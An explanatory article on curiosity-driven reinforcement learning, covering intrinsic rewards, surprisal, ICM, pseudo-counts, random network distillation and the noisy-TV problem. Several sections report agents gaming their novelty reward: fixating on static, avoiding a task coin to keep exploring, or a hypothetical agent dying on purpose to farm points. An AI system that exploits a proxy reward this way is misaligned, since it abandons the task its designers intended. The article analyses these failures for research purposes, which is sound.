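# Curiosity-driven reinforcement learning agents and degenerate novelty seeking

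## What is a curiosity reward?

Curiosity-driven reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods that reward a program for encountering things it cannot yet predict or has rarely seen. Researchers use these rewards to make a program explore when its task gives it little guidance. The rewards have also led programs to stop in front of a screen of static, cause pointless surprises or produce gibberish. These are cases of degenerate novelty seeking, which is behaviour that earns a high novelty reward without the exploration or learning the designers wanted.

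### Agents, rewards and one hard game

Reinforcement learning means improving through trial and error. *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) sets out its standard vocabulary. At each time step, the learner, called the agent, observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that links observed states to actions. The agent learns by adjusting its policy so that actions followed by more reward become more likely.

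The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge is a convenient example, partly because much of the research on curiosity uses it. The player steers a figure through a pyramid of 24 rooms full of ladders, ropes and enemies. For an agent, the observation is the picture on the screen, the actions are the joystick moves and the jump button, and the reward is whatever the last action added to the score. A policy is a rule for choosing an action based on the picture.

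An agent that cared only about the very next reward would play badly, since it would never walk past an empty stretch of floor to reach something valuable. So the agent maximises the return, which is the sum of the rewards it can expect from now on. Usually this is a discounted return:

G = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that sets how far ahead the agent looks by making later rewards count for less. For example, a key worth 100 points that lies 200 steps away adds about 13 points to the return at the starting position if γ = 0.99, and about 82 if γ = 0.999.

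All this works if rewards turn up often enough to learn from, but in Montezuma's Revenge they don't. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists what the player must do to get the first reward, a golden key: climb down a ladder, jump onto a pole, jump onto a raised platform, climb down a second ladder, walk left, jump over an enemy and climb another ladder. Every step before the key has a reward of zero. Until the agent first touches the key, every policy it has tried has the same return, so it can't learn from the rewards that climbing down the ladder was a better idea than jumping off a ledge.

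An untrained agent explores by acting more or less at random, and OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* explains why this fails. The probability of reaching the key in the game is the product of the probabilities of getting through each part of the route. Suppose random button presses get through each of five parts one time in ten. The agent then reaches the key once in 100,000 attempts. With ten such parts, it would succeed once in ten billion. The difficulty grows exponentially with the length of the route, so faster computers only help a little. In the real game, uniformly random actions produce a reward about once in half a million steps.

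Rewards this rare are called sparse. With so few rewards to learn from, ordinary algorithms usually failed to leave the first room and scored 400 points or fewer, according to Uber's *Montezuma’s Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems*. They did even worse on another Atari game, Pitfall. Many actions in Pitfall carry small penalties, such as those for hitting an enemy, so most algorithms learned to stand still and never found the treasure.

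One solution is to write a denser reward by hand, with a few points for each ladder and a few more for the rope. The designer must already know the route, and must write a new reward for every task. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) say that designing such rewards is a notoriously hard engineering problem, and they instead use a reward that the agent generates itself.

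### The second reward

The usual way to combine the two is a weighted sum:

r = r_e + β·r_i

The agent learns from the total reward r. The extrinsic reward r_e comes from the task, in this case the game score. The agent computes the intrinsic reward r_i itself, for example for surprise or for reaching a rarely visited state. The weight β (beta) sets how much r_i counts relative to r_e, which is necessary because game points and units of surprise have no common scale. At β = 0 the agent ignores novelty, as an ordinary agent does, while at a very high β the score hardly matters. If r_e is zero throughout, the agent learns from curiosity alone.

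Choosing β is awkward because the size of the intrinsic reward differs between environments and changes during training. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) dealt with this by dividing the intrinsic reward by a running estimate of how much the intrinsic returns vary.

The words "extrinsic" and "intrinsic" come from psychology, where the first covers working for a prize or a salary and the second covers doing something because it is interesting in itself. Barto concedes that the two are hard to separate formally. Even the reward an animal learns from when it eats is a signal from its own nervous system, so in that sense all reward is internal. For artificial agents, a more workable difference is that an intrinsic reward, such as a curiosity reward, changes as the agent learns. In Montezuma's Revenge, the key is worth the same number of points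 on every visit, while the intrinsic reward for the room around it shrinks as the agent gets to know the room.

Nothing else about the agent has to change, because the algorithm that adjusts the policy works the same way wherever the reward at each step comes from. Jürgen Schmidhuber, the computer scientist who introduced the best-known version of the idea, wrote of curiosity and boredom that "there is no need for devising a separate system". This simplicity is a large part of the appeal, but the drawback is that the learning algorithm optimises fully for whatever r_i happens to measure.

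### Putting a number on surprise

To compute surprise, an agent first uses a forward model to predict its next observation from the current observation and the chosen action. The forward model is learned and is normally a neural network. If a game character stands at the top of a ladder and the action is "down", a trained forward model predicts an image with the character one rung lower. The agent then acts, compares the prediction with what appears on the screen, and trains the forward model on the difference, called the prediction error.

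In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda and colleagues define the intrinsic reward as

r_i = −log p(next observation | current observation, action)

where p is the probability that the forward model gave to what then happened. (They apply it to a compressed description of the screen and not to the raw pixels.) The quantity −log p is called the surprisal, and with logarithms to base 2 its unit is the bit. A fair coin that lands heads had a probability of ½, so the surprisal is 1 bit. An outcome known in advance has a probability of 1 and a surprisal of 0 bits. Any particular face of a die comes to about 2.6 bits. The logarithm makes independent surprises add up: two fair coins give 2 bits.

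Entropy is the average surprisal of all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, because heads and tails each have a surprisal of 1 bit, and a coin with two heads has an entropy of 0. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, heads has a surprisal of only 0.15 bits and tails has 3.3, but tails is rare, so the average is 0.47. A source can therefore produce a very surprising outcome occasionally and still be less surprising on average than a fair coin. An agent that maximises surprisal over the long run will prefer the fair coin to the biased one.

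Many forward models output a single best guess without probabilities. Researchers usually treat this guess as the centre of a bell curve of fixed width. The surprisal of an observation is then its squared distance from the guess, multiplied by a constant, plus another constant. Squared prediction error and surprisal therefore rank events in the same order, and researchers use the two terms almost interchangeably.

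Surprisal depends on the forward model as well as on the world. Suppose the coin is fair but the model assigns heads a probability of 0.9. Half the flips carry 0.15 bits and half carry 3.3, for an average of 1.74 bits. As the model trains on more flips, its estimate moves toward 0.5 and the average surprisal falls to 1 bit, where it stays however long training continues. Of the original 1.74 bits, 0.74 came from the model's wrong estimate and 1 bit came from the coin's randomness.

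The removable part reflects epistemic uncertainty, which more data would reduce. The rest reflects aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness and remains no matter how much data is collected. Someone who has just moved to a new town and is waiting for a bus faces both. A week of waiting will teach them whether the bus comes every ten minutes or every hour, but even after years they won't be able to predict how many red lights a particular bus will hit.

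Burda and colleagues, in their paper on random network distillation, list four possible causes of a high prediction error. The forward model may have seen too few similar examples. The outcome may be random. The model may lack information it needs, or be too simple for the pattern. Finally, the training process may have failed to find the best predictor available. Only the first cause makes prediction error a useful guide to exploration, but in practice the agent receives a single number that combines all four.

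### Two proposals from 1991

Some programs had something like curiosity before anyone rewarded prediction error. Barto mentions Douglas Lenat's AM, a 1976 program that used hand-written rules about what counts as interesting to guide its search. But most later work builds on Schmidhuber's version, which goes back to a 1990 technical report and is usually cited from a conference paper, Schmidhuber (1991), *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers*.

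That system has two parts, a world model (the forward model, in current terms) and a controller that chooses the actions. The controller is rewarded when the world model predicts wrongly, so it learns to produce situations that the model predicts badly. The model trains on those situations and its predictions usually improve. The reward then shrinks and the controller moves on to other situations, which is the "boredom" of the title. In *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)*, Schmidhuber (2019) describes the scheme as a contest inside a single agent, in which the controller maximises the same errors that the world model minimises.

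The second paper, *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991), appeared in the same year and starts from a flaw in the first. If part of the environment is random, the world model will keep making errors there, and the controller will keep collecting reward for them even though the model can't be expected to improve. Later papers most often illustrate this with a television showing static. The paper also raises a less well-known problem. Some parts of the world are learnable but hard, and a sensible learner would start with the easy parts, but rewarding raw error gives it no reason to do so.

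The paper defines curiosity as "the desire to improve a predictor of the reactions of an environment", and changes the reward to match. A third component, the confidence module, learns to estimate how large the world model's error will be in a given situation. After each action, the world model and the confidence module both update on the result. In one version, the intrinsic reward is the module's error estimate before the update minus its estimate afterwards, so the reward is positive when the expected error falls and negative when it rises. The paper adds this to the extrinsic reward, which gives the equation above with β set to 1.

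Under this rule, the agent can earn a reward by watching the coin while its model still expects heads nine times in ten, because the model's error can still fall. Once the model has settled on one half, its error is still large but no longer shrinking, so the reward averages about zero. A wall that never changes also gives no reward, so the coin and the wall both become boring, whereas under the first proposal only the wall does.

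Schmidhuber tested the second proposal in a small simulated world of 100 states, whose reactions were partly random and partly deterministic. The world model's error in predicting the deterministic reactions fell up to ten times faster with the curious controller than with random exploration, because the controller soon concentrated on the states where the model could still improve. The result is encouraging, but he compared the curious controller with random search and not with a controller rewarded for raw error, so it doesn't show how much the second proposal improved on the first. Finding out whether rewards for learning progress hold up in larger worlds took decades of further work.

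The first proposal, rewarding prediction error, remained in use. Prediction error takes little compute, while measuring improvement takes a lot, and *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* still used prediction error in 2018. In *Self-Motivated Development Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements*, Schmidhuber (2005) writes that the original scheme "implicitly and optimistically assumed" that the predictor will improve wherever its error is high. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), a recent post on the same problem, calls it naive to conclude that surprise and curiosity are the same thing.

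The people who build curiosity-driven agents want them to understand their surroundings, but understanding is hard to measure from inside the agent, so they reward surprise instead. This works when the agent is at the top of an unfamiliar ladder, because the surprising move also teaches it something. But an agent watching coin tosses can keep collecting reward for as long as someone keeps tossing, without learning anything. The question for any curiosity reward is whether an agent that maximises it will come to understand its world or settle for the easiest source of surprise.

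## How do prediction-error and count-based curiosity work?

Prediction errors and visit counts are simple to compute in a small environment, such as the one with 100 states in Schmidhuber's experiment. They are much harder to compute from game screens or camera images, because an image contains more detail than a forward model can predict and almost never repeats exactly.

### Why predicting pixels works badly

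The most direct approach has the forward model predict the next screen pixel by pixel and rewards the agent with the squared difference between the prediction and the actual screen. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with an agent that watches leaves moving in a breeze. No forward model can predict where each leaf will be a moment later, so the error stays high and the agent keeps earning reward for as long as it looks at the tree, even though the leaves make no difference to anything it does.

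Pixel error also weights objects by how much of the screen they cover. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, and the forward model is off by 0.1 on each of 5,000 pixels of wall. The squared errors add up to 50. If the model fails to predict that a 40-pixel key will disappear when the agent picks it up, the squared errors add up to at most 40. The agent would earn more reward from the slightly mispredicted wall than from picking up the key.

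The usual remedy is to compress each screen into a short list of numbers, called features or an embedding, and to predict those. According to Pathak and colleagues, good features describe whatever the agent can control and whatever can affect it, such as another driver's car. They leave out things that the agent can't control and that don't affect it, such as the leaves.

### The intrinsic curiosity module

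Pathak and colleagues' design, the intrinsic curiosity module (ICM), learns such features while the agent plays. It has three neural networks, and at each step it does the following:

1. An encoder turns the screen before the action into a list of 288 numbers, written φ(s), and does the same for the screen after the action, φ(s′). Its input is the four most recent frames, each shrunk to 42 × 42 grey pixels, or 7,056 numbers in all.
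2. An inverse model looks at φ(s) and φ(s′) and guesses which action the agent took between them.
3. A forward model looks at φ(s) and the action and predicts φ(s′).
4. The agent receives the forward model's squared error as its intrinsic reward:

r_i = (η/2) · ‖prediction − φ(s′)‖²

The squared double bars mean "square the difference for each of the 288 numbers and add up the squares", and η (eta) is a scaling factor. All three networks then train on the result.

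The inverse model is used to train the encoder. Telling "move left" from "move forward" requires information about how the walls shifted in view, so the encoder learns to record the walls. Leaf positions don't help identify the action, so this training doesn't push the encoder to record them. Without the inverse model, the encoder would learn only from the forward model's errors and could output the same 288 numbers for every screen. The forward model would then always predict correctly, and the agent would never receive any curiosity reward.

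Pathak and colleagues tested the module in a maze of nine rooms built from the shooting game Doom. The agent got a reward of 1 for reaching a vest and nothing otherwise. When the shortest route to the vest was 270 steps, a standard learning algorithm without curiosity never found it, while the same algorithm with ICM learned to reach it every time. A version that predicted raw pixels did about as well, probably because the agent always started in the same room and saw the same wall textures. From 350 steps away, the pixel version failed completely and ICM succeeded in two runs out of three. Three runs per method is a small sample. As a control, the researchers also replaced the curiosity reward with random numbers, and none of those agents reached the vest, so adding extra reward isn't enough by itself.

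They also trained an agent on Super Mario Bros. without any reward from the game. It got through more than 30% of the first level and learned to dodge and kill enemies. They think this is because the agent sees only a small part of the game if Mario dies, and the forward model soon predicts that part well.

Without further training, the same agent covered an average distance of 319 on the third level. After more curiosity training on that level, the average fell to 97.5. The agent kept reaching an obstacle it couldn't pass, and the forward model already predicted everything before that point. With almost no reward left to learn from, the policy slowly got worse, which Pathak and colleagues compare to boredom.

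### Fifty-four environments without a score

These were small experiments on two games. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, by Burda, Pathak and colleagues, extended them to 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., a version of Pong with two learning players, two simulated robotics tasks and two mazes. The researchers trained the agents on curiosity alone and used the game score only to measure their performance.

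They also hid the signal that a game had ended, because it can reveal the goal. In the brick-breaking game Breakout, an agent that earns one point for every step it stays alive will get a high score without any curiosity. In their set-up, losing the last life takes the agent back to the opening screen.

The study compared four kinds of features for the forward model to predict. Burda and colleagues wanted features that stay the same during training, are compact, and keep everything important on the screen. None of the four clearly does all three:

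| Features | Where they come from | Stable | Compact | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | The screen itself | Yes | No | Yes |
| Random features | A network with random weights that never change | Yes | Maybe | Maybe |
| Autoencoder features | A network that learns to compress screens and reconstruct them | No | Yes | Yes |
| Inverse-dynamics features | An encoder that learns to reveal the agent's action, as in ICM | No | Yes | Maybe |

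Random features can be enough in a visually simple game because a network with random weights still gives different outputs for different screens and similar outputs for similar ones. They also give the forward model a fixed target, since the network never changes. Learned features keep shifting during training, so some of the forward model's error comes from changes in the encoder rather than from the game.

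Agents that used raw pixels did badly in every environment. Agents with inverse-dynamics features scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games, compared with 70% for agents with random features. Inverse-dynamics features beat random features in 55% of the games, so learning the features gave only a small advantage. The advantage was clearer in Mario, where agents with either kind of features could transfer what they had learned from one daytime level to another, but only those with inverse-dynamics features could also transfer it to a level with night-time colours.

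The Mario agent, trained with random features on 2,048 parallel copies of the game, discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. The two Pong players learned to keep the ball going for so long that the Atari emulator malfunctioned and began cycling through random background colours. A simulated ant learned a gait resembling walking.

Random play is a low bar, but curious agents did worse than random ones in Atlantis and Ice Hockey. An agent that isn't given the score can still collect points when scoring leads to less predictable states. In Breakout, every brick the ball knocks out earns points and makes the pattern of remaining bricks more complicated and harder to predict. Losing the last life restores the full wall, which the forward model predicts well, so the agent gets little curiosity reward for it.

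Burda and colleagues suggest that this is common because game designers plan a path for the player. New rooms, enemies and obstacles appear as the player progresses, so an agent that looks for new things will also progress. Burda and colleagues did not test this explanation, but if it is right, the 75% figure depends on how people design games as well as on how good the curiosity reward is. Warehouses and chemistry labs are not designed so that new things appear as an agent gets closer to its goal.

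Curiosity can still help if the task itself gives a rare reward. In one of the mazes, agents rewarded only for reaching the goal never found it. Before the researchers added a television to the maze, agents that also had a curiosity reward usually learned to reach the goal every time.

### Counting visits

Count-based methods reward novelty without predicting what happens next. The agent counts its visits n to each state and receives a count bonus that shrinks as n grows, usually 1/n or 1/√n. On the hundredth visit, the bonus is 0.01 under the 1/n rule and 0.1 under 1/√n.

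The bonus uses a square root because the uncertainty in an average estimated from n samples shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. A bonus of that size therefore reflects how much the agent still has to learn about a state's rewards and the results of its actions there. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof that bonuses of 1/n fade too quickly to guarantee near-optimal behaviour. In worlds small enough for the agent to list every state in a table, bonuses of 1/√n do guarantee it.

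Exact counts don't work well for images. An Atari screen has 33,600 pixels, each with 128 possible values, and two screens count as different states even if the only difference is that an enemy stands one pixel further to the left. Nearly every screen is therefore a first visit and earns the maximum bonus, so the agent learns nothing from the bonus about where to go.

Bellemare and colleagues' solution is the pseudo-count, which estimates how often the agent has seen something like the current screen. It uses a density model, a program that looks at all the screens so far and estimates how probable any given screen is. Unlike a forward model, it ignores actions and the order of events. Call the probability of the current screen ρ (rho), and call it ρ′ after the density model has trained on that screen once more. With an ordinary tally, a screen seen N times out of n would have

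ρ = N/n and ρ′ = (N + 1)/(n + 1)

The method assumes that the density model behaves as if it were keeping such a tally, and solves the two equations for N:

N = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

Suppose the density model gives a screen a probability of 2%. If seeing the screen once more raises this to 3%, the pseudo-count is about 2, so the screen is nearly new. If it raises the probability only to 2.01%, the pseudo-count is about 196, because another look at a familiar screen hardly changes the model. A screen that the agent has never seen can have a pseudo-count above zero if it resembles earlier ones, whereas its ordinary count would be zero.

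Bellemare and colleagues checked this on Freeway, a game in which the player moves a chicken across a busy road. Their agent alternated between 250,000 frames of waiting and 250,000 frames of walking. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero the first time and then rose roughly in line with the true number of crossings, even though the cars were in different places each time. It was too low in absolute terms, but it was correctly much lower than the pseudo-count for the start position, and this ranking matters more for exploration than the exact number.

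In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent received a bonus of 0.05/√(N + 0.01), where N is the screen's pseudo-count. The bonus was 0.5 for a completely new screen and about 0.005 for one with a pseudo-count of 100. Within 50 million frames, the agent regularly got through 15 of the 24 rooms, and one run consistently reached 6,600 points.

A pseudo-count is more closely related to learning than it may seem. It is low when seeing a screen once more changes the density model a lot, and a low count earns a larger bonus, so the agent is rewarded for changes in the model rather than for the model's errors. But the model only learns which screens tend to appear, and it can become very good at that without learning what a key does or why a skull is dangerous.

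The method also depends on the density model meeting certain conditions. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017), which replaced the simple pixel-based model with a neural network, lists some of them. Seeing a screen must never lower the probability the model assigns to it, and the model must learn more slowly over time. Neural networks don't automatically meet either condition.

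### Random network distillation

Random network distillation (RND) uses a prediction error to do roughly the job of a count. It needs no density model and no forward model, only two networks that look at the current screen:

1. The target network has random weights that never change. It turns the screen into a list of numbers, which have no particular meaning.
2. The predictor network tries to produce the same list from the same screen, and trains on its mistakes.
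3. The agent's intrinsic reward is the squared difference between the two lists.

Neural networks are usually more accurate on inputs that resemble their training data. The predictor trains on the screens the agent visits, so its error is low in familiar rooms and high in new ones. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda and colleagues demonstrated the effect with handwritten digits. They trained a predictor mostly on zeros, with a varying number of examples of one other digit. The predictor's error on new images of that digit was smaller when its training data included more examples of it.

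The method relies on networks generalising imperfectly. A good enough predictor could copy the target network perfectly, so its error would be zero even on screens it had never seen, and the bonus would vanish everywhere. Ordinary training didn't produce such a predictor in the digit experiment.

RND also differs from a forward model in that its prediction target depends only on the current screen, so a coin toss that makes the next screen unpredictable doesn't make the target unpredictable.

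The designers also changed how the agent treats danger. They estimated future curiosity rewards and future points separately, and let only the curiosity estimate continue past "game over". They illustrate this with a player called Alice, who is considering a risky jump to reach a secret room. If all future reward ended with her death, she would be too cautious to try, even though failing only means replaying the dull opening. The estimate of future points has to stop at "game over", because otherwise an agent could collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat this forever.

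Burda and colleagues compared RND on six hard games with the same learning algorithm without a bonus, and with a bonus based on a forward model's error:

| Game | RND | No bonus | Forward-model error | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 2,497 | 400 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 0 | 1,712 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,351 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 105 | 33 | 69,571 |
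| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,387 | 3,246 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |

RND became famous for its results on Montezuma's Revenge. To the researchers' knowledge, it was the first method to beat the average human at the game without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal data. The best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms, and one run visited all of them and scored 17,500. Agents that never received the game score still found more than half the rooms.

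Among the other games, RND scored far below the average human in Private Eye, Solaris and Pitfall. In Gravitar, the algorithm passed the human average even without a bonus. Most of the experiments used 1.97 billion frames, about a year of play at normal speed.

RND handles short-term choices well, such as whether to touch an object, but not plans that span a whole level. The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has four keys and six doors, and each key works only once. To finish the level, the agent must leave two easy doors closed and save two keys for the last two doors. Opening an easy door earns points immediately, and the curiosity reward for saving a key is too small to offset the points the agent gives up. RND agents found this strategy only rarely and by accident.

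### What overtook these results

In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) tested how much of the progress was due to the bonuses. They gave pseudo-counts, ICM and RND the same learning algorithm and the same 200 million frames. On Montezuma's Revenge, the pseudo-counts from 2016 reached about 5,000 points, and the newer bonuses did no better. On five of six hard games, agents with bonuses did about as well as one that explored by making occasional random moves. On easy games, the bonuses generally didn't help, and pseudo-counts often made the agent worse.

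The comparison is a little unfair to RND, because it left out RND's separate treatment of points and curiosity and used about a tenth of the original training frames. But it suggests that better learning algorithms and longer training explain much of the progress that researchers had credited to curiosity. It also shows that success in Montezuma's Revenge is a poor predictor of success in other games.

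In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 became the first reinforcement learning agent to beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in the Atari collection. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot et al., 2020) describes a curiosity reward that is the product of two parts. The first part compares the current screen with a memory of the current game and fades within minutes. The second uses RND to measure novelty over all of training and can multiply the reward by up to five.

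Agent57 also handles the conflict between curiosity and the task better. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues illustrate this conflict with a room of 15 × 15 squares that is empty except for a coin. Picking up the coin earns a point and ends the game, so a very curious agent does best by avoiding the coin and visiting all the other squares. Agent57 learns 32 policies, from one that ignores curiosity to one that gives it a weight of 0.3. A separate controller picks among them according to the game score alone, so it can switch to a less curious policy when curiosity no longer raises the score.

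Agent57 averaged 9,352 on Montezuma's Revenge. MuZero, a DeepMind agent that plans ahead and had a higher median score across all the games, got zero. Agent57's score isn't directly comparable with RND's 8,152, because only the RND experiments used "sticky actions", where the emulator sometimes repeats the previous button press at random. Agent57 needed 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of play, to pass the human benchmark on every game.

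Its successor, MEME, did so in 390 million frames, or about 75 days of play. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) reports that MEME averaged 9,429 on Montezuma's Revenge with sticky actions, not much more than RND had managed four years earlier. The main advance was that a single agent could now do well on every game.

The highest scores on Montezuma's Revenge came from Go-Explore, which returns to promising places it has already reached and explores from there. It shrinks each screen until similar screens become identical, so states repeat. Kapturowski and colleagues list a Go-Explore score of 43,791 with sticky actions, and *First return, then explore* (2020) reports that one configuration beat the human world record of 1.2 million. The shrinking method is specific to Atari and wouldn't work unchanged on images from a robot's camera.

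### Curiosity bonuses in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use these methods, but mostly as ready-made parts. *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls RND the most popular exploration algorithm but notes that it is hard to tell what its bonus means or how quickly the bonus falls with repeated visits. *Beyond Monotonicity* (2025) adds RND to a system in which several agents learn together, and *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) adds it to an agent that must keep learning without regular resets to a starting position. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) uses RND as the baseline for judging reward functions that a language model writes from a task description.

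The weight β is still a problem. *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that most methods use a fixed, hand-tuned value, and proposes adjusting it automatically. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a bonus that never fades can pull the final policy away from the best solution to the task. This would happen to the agent in the room with the coin.

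*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses prediction error as a penalty instead of a reward when choosing between a language model's answers. A common way to get better answers is to generate several and keep the one that a scoring program rates highest, but this can favour strange answers that fool the scorer. The paper treats a high prediction error as a sign that an answer is unlike familiar data and counts it against the answer, which favours answers closer to that data.

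Robotics researchers still use curiosity to collect experience. *Learning to See through Action* (2026) rewards a robot for errors in both its vision model and its model of how the world changes. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) compare 24 intrinsic rewards in locomotion, object manipulation and open-ended games. They use each reward to collect experience, train a world model on that experience, and test how well the model supports new tasks. This comes closer to testing understanding than a game score does. They conclude that researchers should design the curiosity reward and the feature-learning method together.

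## Why does a curious agent get stuck on a noisy television?

Suppose an agent explores a building and is rewarded only for prediction errors. One room has a television showing static. As the forward model learns what the walls look like and where each door leads, walking around brings less and less reward. The model never learns to predict the static, because no frame helps predict the next. The agent ends up in front of the television, where it keeps collecting reward without learning anything. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

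A repeatedly tossed coin has the same effect, but static gives the agent a much larger reward. If each of the 33,600 pixels on an Atari screen turned black or white at random, a frame would carry 33,600 bits of surprisal, compared with 1 bit for a coin toss.

### Why the reward never runs out

The problem follows from the definition of surprisal. Suppose that an outcome x has a true probability of p(x), and that the forward model gives it a probability of q(x). When x happens, the agent receives −log q(x). Its average reward for the transition is

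average reward = −Σ p(x) · log q(x) = H(p) + D(p‖q)

where Σ means adding up over all possible outcomes. H(p) is the entropy of the transition. D(p‖q), known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is zero when they match and positive otherwise. For the fair coin that a model expects to land heads nine times in ten, H is 1 bit and D is the other 0.74 bits of the average surprisal.

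Training the forward model shrinks D but can't change the entropy H, which is a property of the environment. With a perfect model, D is zero and the average reward is exactly H. Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2022) point out in *Curiosity in Hindsight* that even infinite experience can't lower the average reward any further. A fully predictable transition has zero entropy, so in the long run the agent prefers any random transition to a predictable one, and the most random transition it can repeat gives the highest average reward.

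More training makes the television more attractive to the agent. An untrained model predicts everything poorly, so at first the television gives little more reward than anything else. As the model learns to predict the rest of the building, the rewards there disappear, leaving the static as the only source of reward.

Forward models that output a single best guess have the same problem, with variance in place of entropy. Suppose a pixel is either 0 (black) or 1 (white), with equal probability. The guess with the smallest average squared error is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 every time. On a screen of 200 such pixels, the squared errors add up to 50 on every frame, no matter how long the model trains.

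### A corridor and a screen

Suppose an agent can either walk down a corridor or press a button next to a screen. The corridor has 10 fixed transitions, so each step always leads to the same view. Each button press shows one of 256 equally likely images. For simplicity, assume that the forward model initially assigns equal probability to 256 outcomes everywhere, and that it learns a fixed transition perfectly after one example.

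The first time the agent takes each step in the corridor, its reward is the surprisal, log₂ 256, or 8 bits. Repeating a step yields nothing, so the whole corridor yields 80 bits. Pressing the button yields 8 bits every time, so the total reward from the button equals the corridor's after 10 presses and exceeds it after that. With a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted return at the start is 800 bits for pressing the button forever and about 76 bits for walking the corridor once.

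The model's probabilities for the button were right from the beginning, so the agent had nothing to learn from even the first press, and a reward for information gain would have been zero.

A less random screen only delays the result, and any entropy above zero will produce it given enough time. If the button chose between two images, each press would yield 1 bit, and the agent would need 80 presses to match the corridor.

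The count bonus of 1/√n behaves differently, because it fades at the screen too. The bonuses for m visits to a single state add up to

1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√m ≈ 2√m

If the agent spreads n visits evenly over k states, each state gets n/k visits, and the total reward is about k · 2√(n/k) = 2√(kn). For large n, the 256 images yield about 32√n and the 10 corridor states about 6.3√n. A million visits would yield roughly 32,000 at the screen and 6,300 in the corridor. The screen yields about five times as much only because it has more distinct states.

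Still, the agent doesn't get stuck. Each visit lowers the bonus for that state, so the agent does best by moving to the state it has visited least, and its visits even out over all 266 states. If walking between the screen and the corridor takes no time, the agent spends about 96% of its time at the screen. This is wasteful, but after 10,000 visits it has visited each corridor state almost 40 times, which is plenty for learning a fixed transition.

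A count bonus fades only if the images repeat. A screen with 200 random black-or-white pixels can show 2²⁰⁰ different pictures, a 61-digit number, so the agent will practically never see the same one twice. Each picture therefore counts as a first visit and earns the full bonus of 1, and the agent gets as stuck as one rewarded for surprisal.

This may explain why researchers disagree about whether novelty bonuses are safe from noise. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) states that visit counts reliably avoid noisy televisions in small grid worlds. But in the paper's own video game experiments, agents using random network distillation (RND) got stuck on a television that could show many different photographs. RND's prediction target is deterministic, but that doesn't help if the noise keeps producing new screens.

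### Televisions in mazes and games

*Curiosity-Critic* tests several rewards in a world almost as simple as the corridor and the screen. The world is a 30 × 30 grid of cells, each showing a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. Each cell in the left half has a fixed pattern, while each cell in the right half shows a new random pattern on every visit. The agent starts on the noisy side of the border and takes 35,000 steps, while a world model learns to predict the pattern in each cell.

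An agent rewarded for prediction error spent 11% of its early steps in the learnable half. By step 15,000 the figure had fallen to practically zero and stayed there. The agent's final error on the learnable patterns was 7.1, about the same as an untrained model's, whereas an agent that moved at random reached 2.3. The layout helps the random agent, because the grid has no walls and the learnable half is right next to the starting point. Random movement would do much worse in a maze with long detours.

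The experiment also included two versions of RND that differed only in their input. The version that received the pixel pattern, which was always new in the noisy half, spent 1.3% of its last 5,000 steps in the learnable half. The version that received the cell's coordinates, which repeat, spent 53% of its last 5,000 steps there.

The agent with a count bonus also counted cells, not patterns, so the earlier calculation suggests it should have escaped the noise. It spent 59% of its later steps in the learnable half, but its final error was 5.6, far worse than with random movement. *Curiosity-Critic* attributes the high error to time spent on noisy cells. That can't be the whole explanation, because the random agent spent more time there, about 57% of its last 5,000 steps.

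The results are less clear-cut in larger environments. Burda and colleagues hadn't noticed the problem in the games of their large-scale study, so they tested the thought experiment by putting a television in a maze they had built with the Unity game engine. The maze had nine rooms, and the agent started in the one farthest from the goal. It could move forward, turn left or right by 15 degrees, or do nothing. The researchers added an action that switched the television to a random channel.

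The television drastically slowed learning, both with random features and with inverse-dynamics features, but some agents consistently reached the goal after training for long enough. Besides their curiosity reward, the agents earned a point for reaching the goal, which may be why some of them eventually left the television. An agent with curiosity as its only reward would have had less reason to leave.

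The same problem can appear in an environment without a television. In the RND experiments, the agent with a forward-model bonus scored only 400 points on Montezuma's Revenge. Burda and colleagues found it going back and forth between two rooms.

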